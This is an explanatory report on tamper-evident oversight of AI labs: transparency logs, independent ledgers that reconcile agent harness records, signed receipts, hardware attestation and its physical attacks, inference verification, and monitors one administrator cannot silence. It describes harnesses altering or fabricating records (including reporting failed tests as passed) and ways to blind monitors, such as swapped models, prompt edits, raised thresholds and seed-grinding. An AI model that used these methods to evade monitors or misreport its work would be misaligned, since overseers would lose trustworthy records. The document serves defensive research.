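A public log does not have to reveal confidential information. According to a poster by Möller, each Sigsum entry is 128 bytes and consists of a hash of the data, a hash of the signer's public key and a signature. Sigsum's suggested uses include logging emergency access and direct logins to servers, both of which a lab would want to record.

For a change to the monitor's threshold, the lab's deployment program would submit a commitment to the signed proposal. It would wait for an inclusion proof and five of seven witness signatures, then pass the proof to the monitor with the new settings. Outsiders would see a meaningless 32-byte number. The safety team would receive the proposal and the random string behind the commitment, which together *open* it, and could confirm that the logged change was the one it had approved. The same method suits at least four kinds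 of record:

| Record | When to log it | Who or what should insist on the proof | What it can later show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor settings | Before they take effect | The monitor | Which thresholds and exemptions applied on a given day |
| Evaluation plan | Before the first test | The release approvers | Whether the lab changed its tests or limits after seeing the scores |
| Hash of the model's weights | Before testing | The servers that load the model | Whether the released model is the one the lab tested |
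| Approvals | As soon as people sign them | The release gate | Who approved what, and whether they did so before the release |

The third column matters most, because a disloyal employee will not log a change unless software requires the proof. As with threshold signatures, the administrator must not be able to change the software that checks the proof.

The timing of commitments leaks a little information. A competitor or attacker who saw a burst of entries at three in the morning might infer that the lab was dealing with an emergency. The lab could avoid this by collecting its commitments in a private Merkle tree and publishing only the root every ten minutes, whether or not anything had changed. Each record would then need two short proofs, one for the private tree and one for the public log's tree, and urgent changes would have to wait for the next root.

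Outside watchers cannot judge entries they cannot read. The safety team has to read every entry, and an outside auditor could demand that the lab open a random sample. If the lab refuses or claims to have lost a record, the commitment shows only that the record existed, so someone other than the administrator should keep copies of the records and their random strings. When privacy rules require the lab to delete a record, it can destroy the contents and leave the hash in the log, and the proofs for every other entry will still work.

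Standards for this arrangement are starting to appear. A draft hosted by the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, describes a log whose entries are typically hashes of signed records and whose checkpoints go to witnesses outside the organisation.

The nearest examples at AI companies cover software and model files. Nvidia began signing the models in its NGC catalogue with Sigstore's tools in July 2025. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the company's AICR software enters signed statements in Sigstore's public log by default. xAI's public page of Grok prompts comes closer to oversight. It is kept in Git, which links each version to the last with a hash chain, so anyone who kept a copy would notice a rewrite, but no witnesses sign the history. It is unclear whether any leading lab logs its monitor settings, evaluation plans or approvals with outside witnesses. Outsiders could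 tell if one did, because the log's checkpoints would be public even though the records behind them were not.

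## Records of AI agents written by more than one party

The proofs from a public log with honest witnesses show that nobody changed or removed an entry after it was added (*integrity*), but not that the entry was true when it was written or that the log has an entry for every action (*completeness*).

Financial auditors look for records that the company they are auditing did not write, such as confirmations from its bank. AI oversight can similarly use a *second writer*, a party outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events.

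### What a signed log can never confirm

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no rule can confirm compliance using only a log that the audited party wrote. For example, if a policy requires a person to approve every email that an agent sends, and the agent's side writes and signs the log, no rule can confirm from that log alone that every email was approved.

1. In one version of March, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both.
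2. In another version, the agent also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The signed log is identical.
3. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both versions. "Compliant" would be wrong in one, and "not compliant" would be wrong in the other.
4. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". Any log could hide an omission like this, so the auditor can never confirm compliance from the log alone.

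Signatures, hash chains and witnesses don't help, because they protect only the entries that the agent's side chose to submit.

Showing that somebody broke the policy is easier than confirming compliance. If the record of approvals is complete, one unapproved email is enough to show a violation. To confirm compliance, an auditor needs a record that would have revealed any unapproved email. The proof also assumes that the agent's side omits actions but never invents them, but a compromised operator might do both.

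Zhao applies this to an invented firm which states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires its authorisation server, which issues permissions, to hold an approval for each email with an attachment, naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. An auditor compares the logs kept by the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway. All three agree on one email. For a second, the agent logged a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval, so the firm's statement is false. The auditor can't reach a conclusion about a third because the server lost its log for that hour. The gateway also lists four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's validly signed log lists three. A person might have sent the fourth from the same account, so even an independent record may not show who acted.

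### Records written by the agent's own software

An AI agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the program that runs tools for the model and usually writes the record of what happened. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks with public source code in *Hearsay*, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The best three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it. The researchers used an AI model for the audit and required it to quote code for each verdict. A model from another company also found no record that could be checked without trusting the harness. The audit excluded closed-source products, such as Claude Code, so it reveals little about the tools that labs build for themselves.

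The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody had edited the records after aider wrote them.

Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, requested a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made, though each record looked orderly.

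Careful reading does not make up for this. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place by removing, adding or changing a message (for example, turning a failed test into a pass). They showed the originals and the altered copies separately to three AI models and a panel of twenty people.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
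| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

If a lab produces 10,000 records a night and someone alters ten of them, a reader with Claude Sonnet 5's detection and false-alarm rates would catch about five and wrongly flag about 500 others. The researchers refined their alterations until a strong model shown both versions could not tell which was altered, so cruder tampering should be easier to spot. Newer models may also do better, but no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

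The models were good at a different task, diagnosing what had gone wrong in a run, and named the fault in 74% to 91% of cases. But they overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that rested on anything besides the agent's own words. An investigator who relied on such a model could get a correct diagnosis but trust the record behind it too much.

### Comparing two records

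A harness has to call a model and has to act on a computer. Dai and colleagues put a second writer at both points. A separate program kept a *ledger* of every request to the model, every reply, every process started and every file changed, and the harness could not write to it. They then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions, a procedure known as *two-way reconciliation*:

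1. Split both into comparable units, such as one message or one tool call.
2. Look for each ledger unit in the record. A missing unit is an omission.
3. Look for each record unit in the ledger. A missing unit is an invention or a rewrite.
4. Set aside text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message, using a list of exemptions fixed in advance.
5. Investigate whatever is left.

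Both directions are necessary. A harness that recorded every real event and added one invented approval would pass step 2.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all their rules before running three harnesses 84 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records for invented or rewritten messages. It reported missing messages in some clean records, but SWE-agent had actually omitted them. This sample is too small to rule out a 3% false-alarm rate, since 84 clean records would produce no false alarms about 8% of the time at that rate. A lab with ten thousand runs a night would then get about 300 false alarms a night, so it would need a larger trial before relying on the method.

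The comparison detected alterations in 109 of another 115 altered records, which were in five formats. Its false-alarm rate on these records is less certain. It flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals when it used the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, and the number fell to one only after they extended the list. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the harness never sends a run's last tool output back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic has no copy to compare. Exempting that output removes these false alarms but creates a blind spot, and the output may be the test result that a saboteur most wants to change. The ledger holds only the exit code of the process that produced it, which usually indicates success or failure.

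Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the sentence had ever occurred. A stricter version, which lets each ledger entry match only once, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

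A harness could instead tell the model that a failed test passed, which would also put the false result in the ledger of model traffic. The researchers built such a harness, and it misreported a failed test in 11 runs. The log of processes exposed all 11 because it held the real exit code.

These tests covered fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, much less than a lab's agents may do in a night. The researchers also assumed that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To check this, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. Most companies could use this safeguard, but an AI lab is its own model provider, so the same platform administrator might control the provider's copies along with everything else.

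### Where a second writer can sit

No single position shows everything an agent does, and some positions are easier than others to put under separate control.

| Position | What it can record | What it misses | Who could run it for an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, which carries traffic to and from the model | Requests and replies | Whether the harness gave the model true information | A security team separate from the platform administrator |
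| Tool gateway, which carries out the agent's commands | Commands, processes and changed files | Actions that take another route | The same security team, or a third team |
| Authorisation server | Who approved which action, and when | Whether the action happened | The team that manages staff accounts |
| Receiving service, such as a code host or mail provider | What arrived from the agent | Work that never leaves the lab | An outside company |

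A gateway's record is complete only if agents cannot bypass the gateway. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each agent to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded. This setup fails closed, because an agent that cannot reach the logging program cannot reach the model either. It also lets whoever runs that program halt every agent, so the lab would need a backup run by a different administrator.

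The chief executive can still give orders to every team inside the company. Only the receiving service in the last row is likely to be outside that authority.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service an agent contacts should sign a receipt for what it received. In his protocol, Sello, the agent carries an access token containing the public encryption key of its *owner*, the person or organisation it works for. The token's issuer has signed the token, so the agent cannot substitute another key. When the agent calls a service, the process runs as follows:

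1. The service verifies the token, then carries out the request or refuses it.
2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key, and sends it to a public log with witnesses.
4. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, verifies the signatures and decrypts the contents.

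Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent, the systems it runs on, its network connection and all the monitoring around it. This attacker still cannot forge a receipt without a service's signing key. In the imaginary lab, the platform administrator could rewrite the harness's record but not the receipts, so the safety team could hold the owner's key and compare the receipts with the record.

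The protocol cannot detect a service that colludes with the attacker, because a false receipt from a genuine service has a valid signature. If an action involved several services, receipts from the others might reveal the false one, but Figuera offers this as an extra safeguard without guaranteeing it. If every service colludes, nothing in the protocol reveals it. An agent leaves no receipts if it does nothing or contacts no participating service. An agent with a stolen token would produce receipts, but the safety team would not know to look for them.

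Even when receipts are accurate, a log can omit some of them from search results. For example, a log that holds twenty matching receipts could return only ten, each with a valid proof. The owner can avoid this by downloading the whole log or by having services send receipts to several logs.

Receipts require little computing time or storage. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, not counting the delay of sending it to a real log, and each receipt took up 467 bytes. The larger obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026. However, an AI lab is a large customer of its cloud provider and code host, so it could ask for signed receipts in its contracts without waiting for a general standard.

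*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) has a similar purpose but a different source of evidence. It describes a recorder run by the same company as the agent. The recorder logs each proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval and the result. About every hundred events, it publishes a 32-byte hash on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. This *anchoring* does much the same job as witnesses, and two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler et al. estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain.

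Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four kinds of tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone missed edits to the final event and could not detect a split view, while the full system caught every attempt. But the researchers exclude completeness from their goals, and the recorder would anchor false entries as well as true ones. Storing hashes of one party's record on a blockchain does not add a second writer. The two designs work better together because receipts from outside services can test whether the record is complete, and anchoring stops anyone from rewriting it later.

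### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act requires logging for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. These contents include the time of each use and the people who verified the results.

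These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An EU amendment adopted that July, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly.

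Article 12 does not specify who writes the log, how to detect tampering, or whether a separate record must exist. A company could apparently comply with a log that its own administrator can edit. Zhao adds that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls also do not capture many failures in how people and AI systems work together, such as confusion over who was supposed to check a result. Article 12's duties depend on a system's use or the product it belongs to, so they probably do not cover an AI lab's internal coding agents.

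### Privacy, storage and retention

A second writer creates another copy of sensitive data. A ledger of model traffic contains everything that people typed and every file that agents read, including customers' personal data and unpublished research. Whoever runs the ledger could leak it all. Dai and colleagues calculated that their ledger had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but their stored version was 2.78 times the size.

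Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields needed to answer the question. For the email policy, these are the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the sending account. Sello receipts likewise contain hashes instead of content. However, an investigator with only a hash can confirm that a surviving file is the right one but cannot recover a lost one.

Agent Flight Recorder keeps full records but encrypts each event with its own key, so the company can disclose events one at a time, as with the sealed transcripts described earlier. Deleting a single event is harder, because the program can recalculate each event's key from a key for the whole batch, and the batch key from a master secret. Anyone who still holds the batch key or the master secret can therefore recover an event's key after it has been erased. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying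 keys would satisfy European data-protection law, which continues to apply to logs under the amended AI Act.

The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. This applies to companies that supply high-risk systems (*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) and to those that use them (*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission). The duty covers only logs under the company's own control, so it does not require a company to preserve a record that an outside service holds. Contracts with second writers would need to specify how long those writers keep their copies.

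Six months is short for insider cases. The Google engineer's first uploads were about nineteen months old when he resigned. A lab could delete full transcripts after several months but keep a short record of each consequential action, with hashes, for several years. The second writer should keep its record for as long as the lab keeps its own. Otherwise, a compromised operator could wait until the independent copy expires and then present a false account.

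## Proving which model and which code ran

A ledger kept by a second writer can show that the imaginary lab's monitor read a transcript and gave it a suspicion score of 5 out of 100, but not which model produced the score. The platform administrator could have swapped in a weaker model, added a line to the monitor's prompt telling it to ignore one agent, or installed a program that always returns 5. The evaluation lead could also test one model and hand over another for release. A transparency log may hold the hash of the approved weights, but a server can still load different ones.

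The lab has three ways to show which model and which code ran. The server's processor can sign a statement of what it is running, someone else can rerun a sample of the work, or the server can produce a mathematical proof of the computation.

### Attestation

An *attestation* is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. It depends on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or alter it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell hardware with this feature. If the lab ran its monitor this way, with a server belonging to the safety team as the verifier, the process would work as follows:

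1. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it. The processor combines these hashes into one value, much like a hash chain, so a change to any piece changes the result. Engineers call this *measured boot*.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the measured value, the random number and a new public key. The matching private key exists only in the protected memory. The processor's own signing key carries a certificate from the manufacturer.
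4. The verifier checks the signature and looks up the measured value in a list of approved software. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old statement.
5. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts the key to the monitor's weights so that only the approved program can read it.

If an administrator alters the monitor, the altered program cannot decrypt the weights. But the administrator could start a different monitor that needs no key, so the gateway that carries out the agents' commands should reject any score that the attested program has not signed.

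The measured value covers only what the machine loaded at startup. A monitor usually reads its weights and prompt later, so the measured program has to hash those files too and refuse any that the safety team has not approved. Otherwise the administrator could rewrite the prompt and the attestation would still be valid.

The approved list contains hashes of compiled programs, which people cannot easily read, so whoever runs the build server could slip in code that is absent from the source. A *reproducible build* prevents this. Two teams compile the same source with the same tools on separate machines, and should get files that match byte for byte. If the hashes differ, somebody has to explain why before the program goes on the list.

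Apple combined attestation with a transparency log in Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple records every production software image in a public append-only log and publishes the images for researchers to inspect. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it. Apple could still release a malicious image, but researchers would have a copy to examine. An AI lab that wanted to keep its software secret could log cryptographic commitments to its images instead of publishing them.

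Attestation adds little work to each request. The larger burden is maintenance, because every software update needs a new build, a new review and a new entry on the approved list.

### When the compromised operator owns the building

In autumn 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on trusted hardware, all using an *interposer*, a small device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard. The interposer for one of them, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop it. Intel (2025) explains that Battering RAM redirected memory accesses to read and write protected data, while WireTap, another of the three, passively observed encrypted memory and built a dictionary for translating it.

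The third attack, TEE.fail, did the most damage to attestation. The Hacker News (2025) reports that its equipment cost under $1,000 and extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protections, so that AI workloads could run without trusted hardware. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the two earlier attacks worked only on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system, which a platform administrator already does.

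Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a statement that the approved monitor is running when it is not. The verifier would accept the signature and release the key to the weights.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. Chipmakers generally don't promise that their products will stop attacks that need physical access. That is reasonable when the customer rents servers from a well-guarded cloud provider, but much less useful to an AI lab that owns its data centre and wants protection from its own staff.

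Attestation is still useful against an AI agent or an administrator who works remotely, since neither can plug in an interposer. To guard against technicians with access to the machines, the lab would need locked cages and two-person entry. The verifier should also accept keys only from processors it has recorded in particular racks, because otherwise an attacker might pass attestation with a key extracted from a second-hand server. Guarding against the chief executive would require keeping the hardware in a building that someone else controls.

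### Rerunning a sample

*Recomputation* needs no special hardware. An independent party picks a random sample of recorded outputs, runs the approved model on the same prompts and compares the results. Because this checks only a sample, it is more likely to catch a widespread substitution than a single altered answer.

Checking a model's output takes less computing time than generating it, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while a checker can process the finished text all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times.

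Proving which model ran is difficult because an honest server may give different answers to the same question. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in that order rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can change which of two similarly likely tokens it picks, after which the texts diverge.

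Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying batch sizes as the main reason AI services give inconsistent answers. In one of the lab's tests, a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off and produced 80 different texts.

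A checker therefore has to tell harmless rounding from tampering. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing the model's internal numbers (its *activations*) instead of its words. Every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, compressed into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes them and counts how many differ substantially in size. In the tests, honest reruns on different hardware and software disagreed on at most 28 of the 128 values, while a changed system prompt altered at least 67. With a limit of 38 mismatches, the method produced no false positives or false negatives. It also told four models apart.

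Those tests used fairly obvious changes. Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and slight further training of a model to be much harder to detect, and either might be enough to blind a monitor to one agent. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used the method while training a model with the help of strangers' computers. Validators could check a random sample of the work, and machines that failed a check were penalized.

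Matching activations show only that a model could have processed a text, not that it wrote the text. A compromised operator could type "nothing suspicious" by hand, run the approved model over those words and record genuine activations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls this kind of evidence a proof of "reconstructability" rather than authentic generation.

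Karvonen and colleagues close this loophole by also checking how the model chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*. Many servers then add random noise *gᵢ*, scaled by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and pick the token with the highest total:

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*

The noise comes from a number called a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can reproduce it. The checker then measures how far the recorded token falls short of the token that should have won:

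*δ* = *z*(checker's token) − *z*(recorded token)

If the two tokens are the same, *δ* is zero. Rounding could easily explain a difference between totals of 12.31 and 12.30, but not between 12.31 and 7.00. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly with a shared seed.

This method, Token-DiFR, needed 300 tokens to distinguish almost perfectly between an unmodified model and a cheaper version with coarsely rounded weights, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, it could not reliably detect the smallest changes when the servers running the unmodified model used a mixture of hardware, though it could when the checker's setup matched the server's. A lab that tested 1,000 batches of text a day at the same false-positive rate would have about ten false alarms a day to investigate.

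The operator must not be free to choose the seed. If the approved monitor raised an alert 99% of the time on some transcript, an operator could try a few hundred seeds and keep one that produced no alert, and the result would pass every check. The lab could prevent this by computing each seed from a hash of the transcript and a secret that the safety team had committed to beforehand.

Recomputation also reuses the recorded prompt without checking it. If the administrator adds an instruction to the monitor's prompt and records the altered version, the rerun will match. The checker has to compare the prompt with the one in the transparency log, and the transcript with a second writer's record.

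Finally, the checker needs the model's weights. Giving a second team its own copy creates another place to steal them from, which conflicts with RAND's advice to limit access. A safer arrangement would keep the checking servers inside the lab's most protected network, under an administrator who has no control over the monitor.

### Making outputs exactly repeatable

If a server always gave the same output for the same input, a checker could treat any mismatch as a fault. Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that servers can do this if the model's basic operations are rewritten so that batch size doesn't affect their results. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this idea.

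Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these modes with two small models. They varied how the server grouped requests, divided up prompts and reused earlier work, then checked whether the model's scores for the next token matched to the last bit. Adding up their 784 comparisons for each model gives these results:

| Software and mode | Exact matches, Llama 3.1 8B | Exact matches, Gemma 3 4B |
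|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 36% | 10% |
| vLLM, repeatable (two versions) | 100% and 100% | 27% and 57% |
| SGLang, ordinary | 34% | 17% |
| SGLang, repeatable (two versions) | 100% and 51% | 37% and 43% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% |

A lab that tested only the Llama model might have concluded that vLLM's repeatable mode was reliable, then accused an honest operator after switching to Gemma. Vosti, the researchers' own system, has a machine-checked proof that its results do not depend on how the server schedules its work. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof still requires trusting some components, including the compiler that translates the code for the graphics processor (GPU).

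Estimates of how much making output repeatable slows inference vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at about 61.5% for the first version of Thinking Machines Lab's method and 34% after SGLang's developers improved it. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% more delay with its own software. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed by 56%. The newer *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch instead of rewriting every operation, and achieved 15% to 324% more throughput than the rewritten operations. A lab could avoid slowing its customers' requests by running its monitors on separate servers, where even a substantial slowdown might be acceptable.

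The slowdown may be entirely avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary software already gives identical results if the checker knows the type of GPU, the software versions, the weights, how the server splits the model across GPUs, and the batch size. The exceptions were a few operations in which parallel calculations add to the same total in no fixed order. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the server has to record one extra number for each step.

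Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so a checker would not need to own the same hardware. The checker could use the rounding errors as evidence, because an operator who secretly changed the software or added an unreported request to a batch would often change them. The program is a proof of concept that has not yet been optimised for speed, and its one complete test used a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than a leading lab's.

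### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let an outside auditor verify a model's computation without seeing the weights or trusting the lab's hardware or staff. The lab first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each output it wants to prove, it then runs a program that produces a short proof that the committed model turns this input into this output. Anyone can verify the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights.

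Such proofs take an enormous amount of computing. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, which needed 986 seconds to generate a commitment and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues multiplied figures like these by the 2,000 passes needed to write 2,000 tokens, and arrived at 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs for a single answer.

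That calculation is too pessimistic for an audit. As in recomputation, the text already exists, so one pass can cover all of it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, uses the 803-second figure to estimate what random proofs could establish about a company with 200,000 GPUs:

| GPUs making proofs | Share of the company's GPUs | Proofs per day | A day without failures rules out, with 95% confidence, more than |
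|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | About 110 | 2.7% of requests altered |
| 10 | 0.005% | About 1,100 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | About 11,000 | 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | About 108,000 | 0.0028% |

For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation, so the same assurance would require ten times as many GPUs. This assumes that a trend measured on small models continues. Even with that increase, proving a sample of outputs looks affordable for a large company, but proving every output remains infeasible.

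Rounding is a problem here too, because these proofs work with whole numbers and so describe a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. The two calculations usually give very similar scores, but a checker would again have to tolerate small differences. Reproducing a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. Most current systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which a lab may consider a trade secret.

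### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic has tried to verify its own models' outputs because, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), it worried that sophisticated attackers might modify the models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' aims. In April 2026 it set itself a deadline of 30 September to build a prototype that would tie each output to a specific set of weights.

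On 19 October, Anthropic reported success with a prototype in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). The prototype runs on production inference, the systems that generate Claude's answers, and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic also began signing all of its internal token traffic, and this has revealed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Anthropic now prefers the name "inference verification" to the original "provable inference", because it believes that several methods can protect the token stream and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

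A signature can reveal that somebody changed a text on its way from one system to another. But a substituted model could sign its own output, so only the check on the weights addresses substitution. Anthropic did not describe how that check works, how often it is wrong or who holds the signing keys. If one administrator controls both the keys and the checker, the system would protect against outsiders and faults but not against that administrator.

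The glitch is a small result, but it shows that signatures can expose an error in live traffic that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. It also illustrates that a failed check, in any such system, does not reveal whether the cause was sabotage, a software bug or a faulty chip. The lab should decide in advance who investigates a failure, and that should not be the administrator whose system failed the check.

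### Verification between parties that distrust each other

Cankaya's *System Overview* is a working draft for a much harder case, in which rival countries agree to limit AI development and each wants to check the other's data centres. Neither would accept a statement signed by a chip that the other might have tampered with. The design therefore avoids any processor that both sides have to trust:

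1. Simple devices on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
2. The owner of the servers keeps the data and a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The owner must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
4. At least three computers rerun the work separately. The owner trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
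5. A result leaves the sealed area only if all three agree, and it normally reveals nothing except whether the sample passed.

The fast GPUs that rerun the computations may be untrustworthy, so a much simpler device gives them the input but withholds the recorded answer, which leaves a compromised GPU with nothing to copy. The network devices also keep a second record, so the owner cannot leave a computation off the list if its results travelled over a monitored cable. Guards and sensors would have to stop the owner from sending results another way, such as by radio or over the power lines.

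Nobody has built the whole system, and several parts exist only as research prototypes. Cankaya hopes to keep the system's cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. A single AI lab could use a far simpler version, in which the security team runs the hashing devices and a separate administrator runs a few machines to do the recomputing.

An AI model sealed inside trusted hardware could also judge what the records mean. In one design, the model's weights are public, and the lab and an outside auditor both sign a plan that fixes its instructions, code and answer format. The lab then encrypts its records so that only the attested program can read them. The outside auditor might learn one yes-or-no answer a week, such as whether any agent had changed the monitor's settings without approval. An open-source prototype can carry out such plans, but its developers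 have not yet secured it or tested it against a determined opponent.

Because the auditing model is public, a dishonest lab could test text on its own copy until it found some that misled the model. Choosing at random among several models after the lab has submitted its records could make this harder. The lab might also own the building that houses the hardware, which would expose the auditor to the attacks of 2025. The auditor can judge only the records it receives, so an outsider would have to return regularly to confirm that the lab's real systems still feed into it.

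## Monitors that one administrator cannot silence

Attestation and reruns can show that the imaginary lab's agent monitor is running the approved model, but not that it received every transcript or that anybody read its alerts. An administrator can silence a monitor by disabling any of its five parts. In the table, a *workload* is any job that calls a model, such as a training run, an evaluation or a coding agent's task.

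| Part | How someone could disable it | Who could do so, besides the platform administrator | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of transcripts | Run a workload out of the monitor's sight, or send edited copies | Anyone who writes or launches agent code, including an agent | A gateway that every workload must pass; a second writer's record |
| Model and prompt | Install a weaker model, or tell the model to ignore one agent | Whoever maintains the monitor's software | Two signatures on each change; attestation or reruns |
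| Alert threshold | Raise it until nothing qualifies | Whoever tunes the monitor to reduce false alarms | Two signatures; planted test cases |
| Alert routing | Send alerts to a mailbox that nobody reads | Whoever runs the paging or email service | Separate delivery to two teams; numbered alerts |
| Power to stop the work | Ignore or cancel the order to stop | Whoever runs the servers that the agents use | A gateway that refuses stopped jobs; two people to lift a stop |

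The two-person approval described earlier protects the monitor's model, prompt and threshold, as long as the monitor rejects settings that don't have both signatures. The list of people who receive alerts needs the same protection. A lab might overlook this list if it sits in a separate paging service that the signature check doesn't cover.

### A gateway that every workload must pass

The simplest way to monitor agents is to include the monitoring program in each workload's code. But then everyone who writes a workload decides whether the lab monitors it, and forgetting to include the program has the same effect as sabotage. A gateway removes that choice. In the imaginary lab it could work like this:

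1. The servers that run the model accept requests only from the gateway.
2. Every workload has a job number, and the gateway refuses requests without one.
3. The gateway itself copies each request and reply to the monitor.
4. The monitor returns a signed receipt for each copy. If the receipts stop, so does the gateway's service to that job.

The last step makes the system fail closed. Counting the receipts also shows whether any transcripts are missing. If the gateway sent 10,000 transcripts overnight and the monitor signed for 9,700, somebody has to explain what happened to the other 300.

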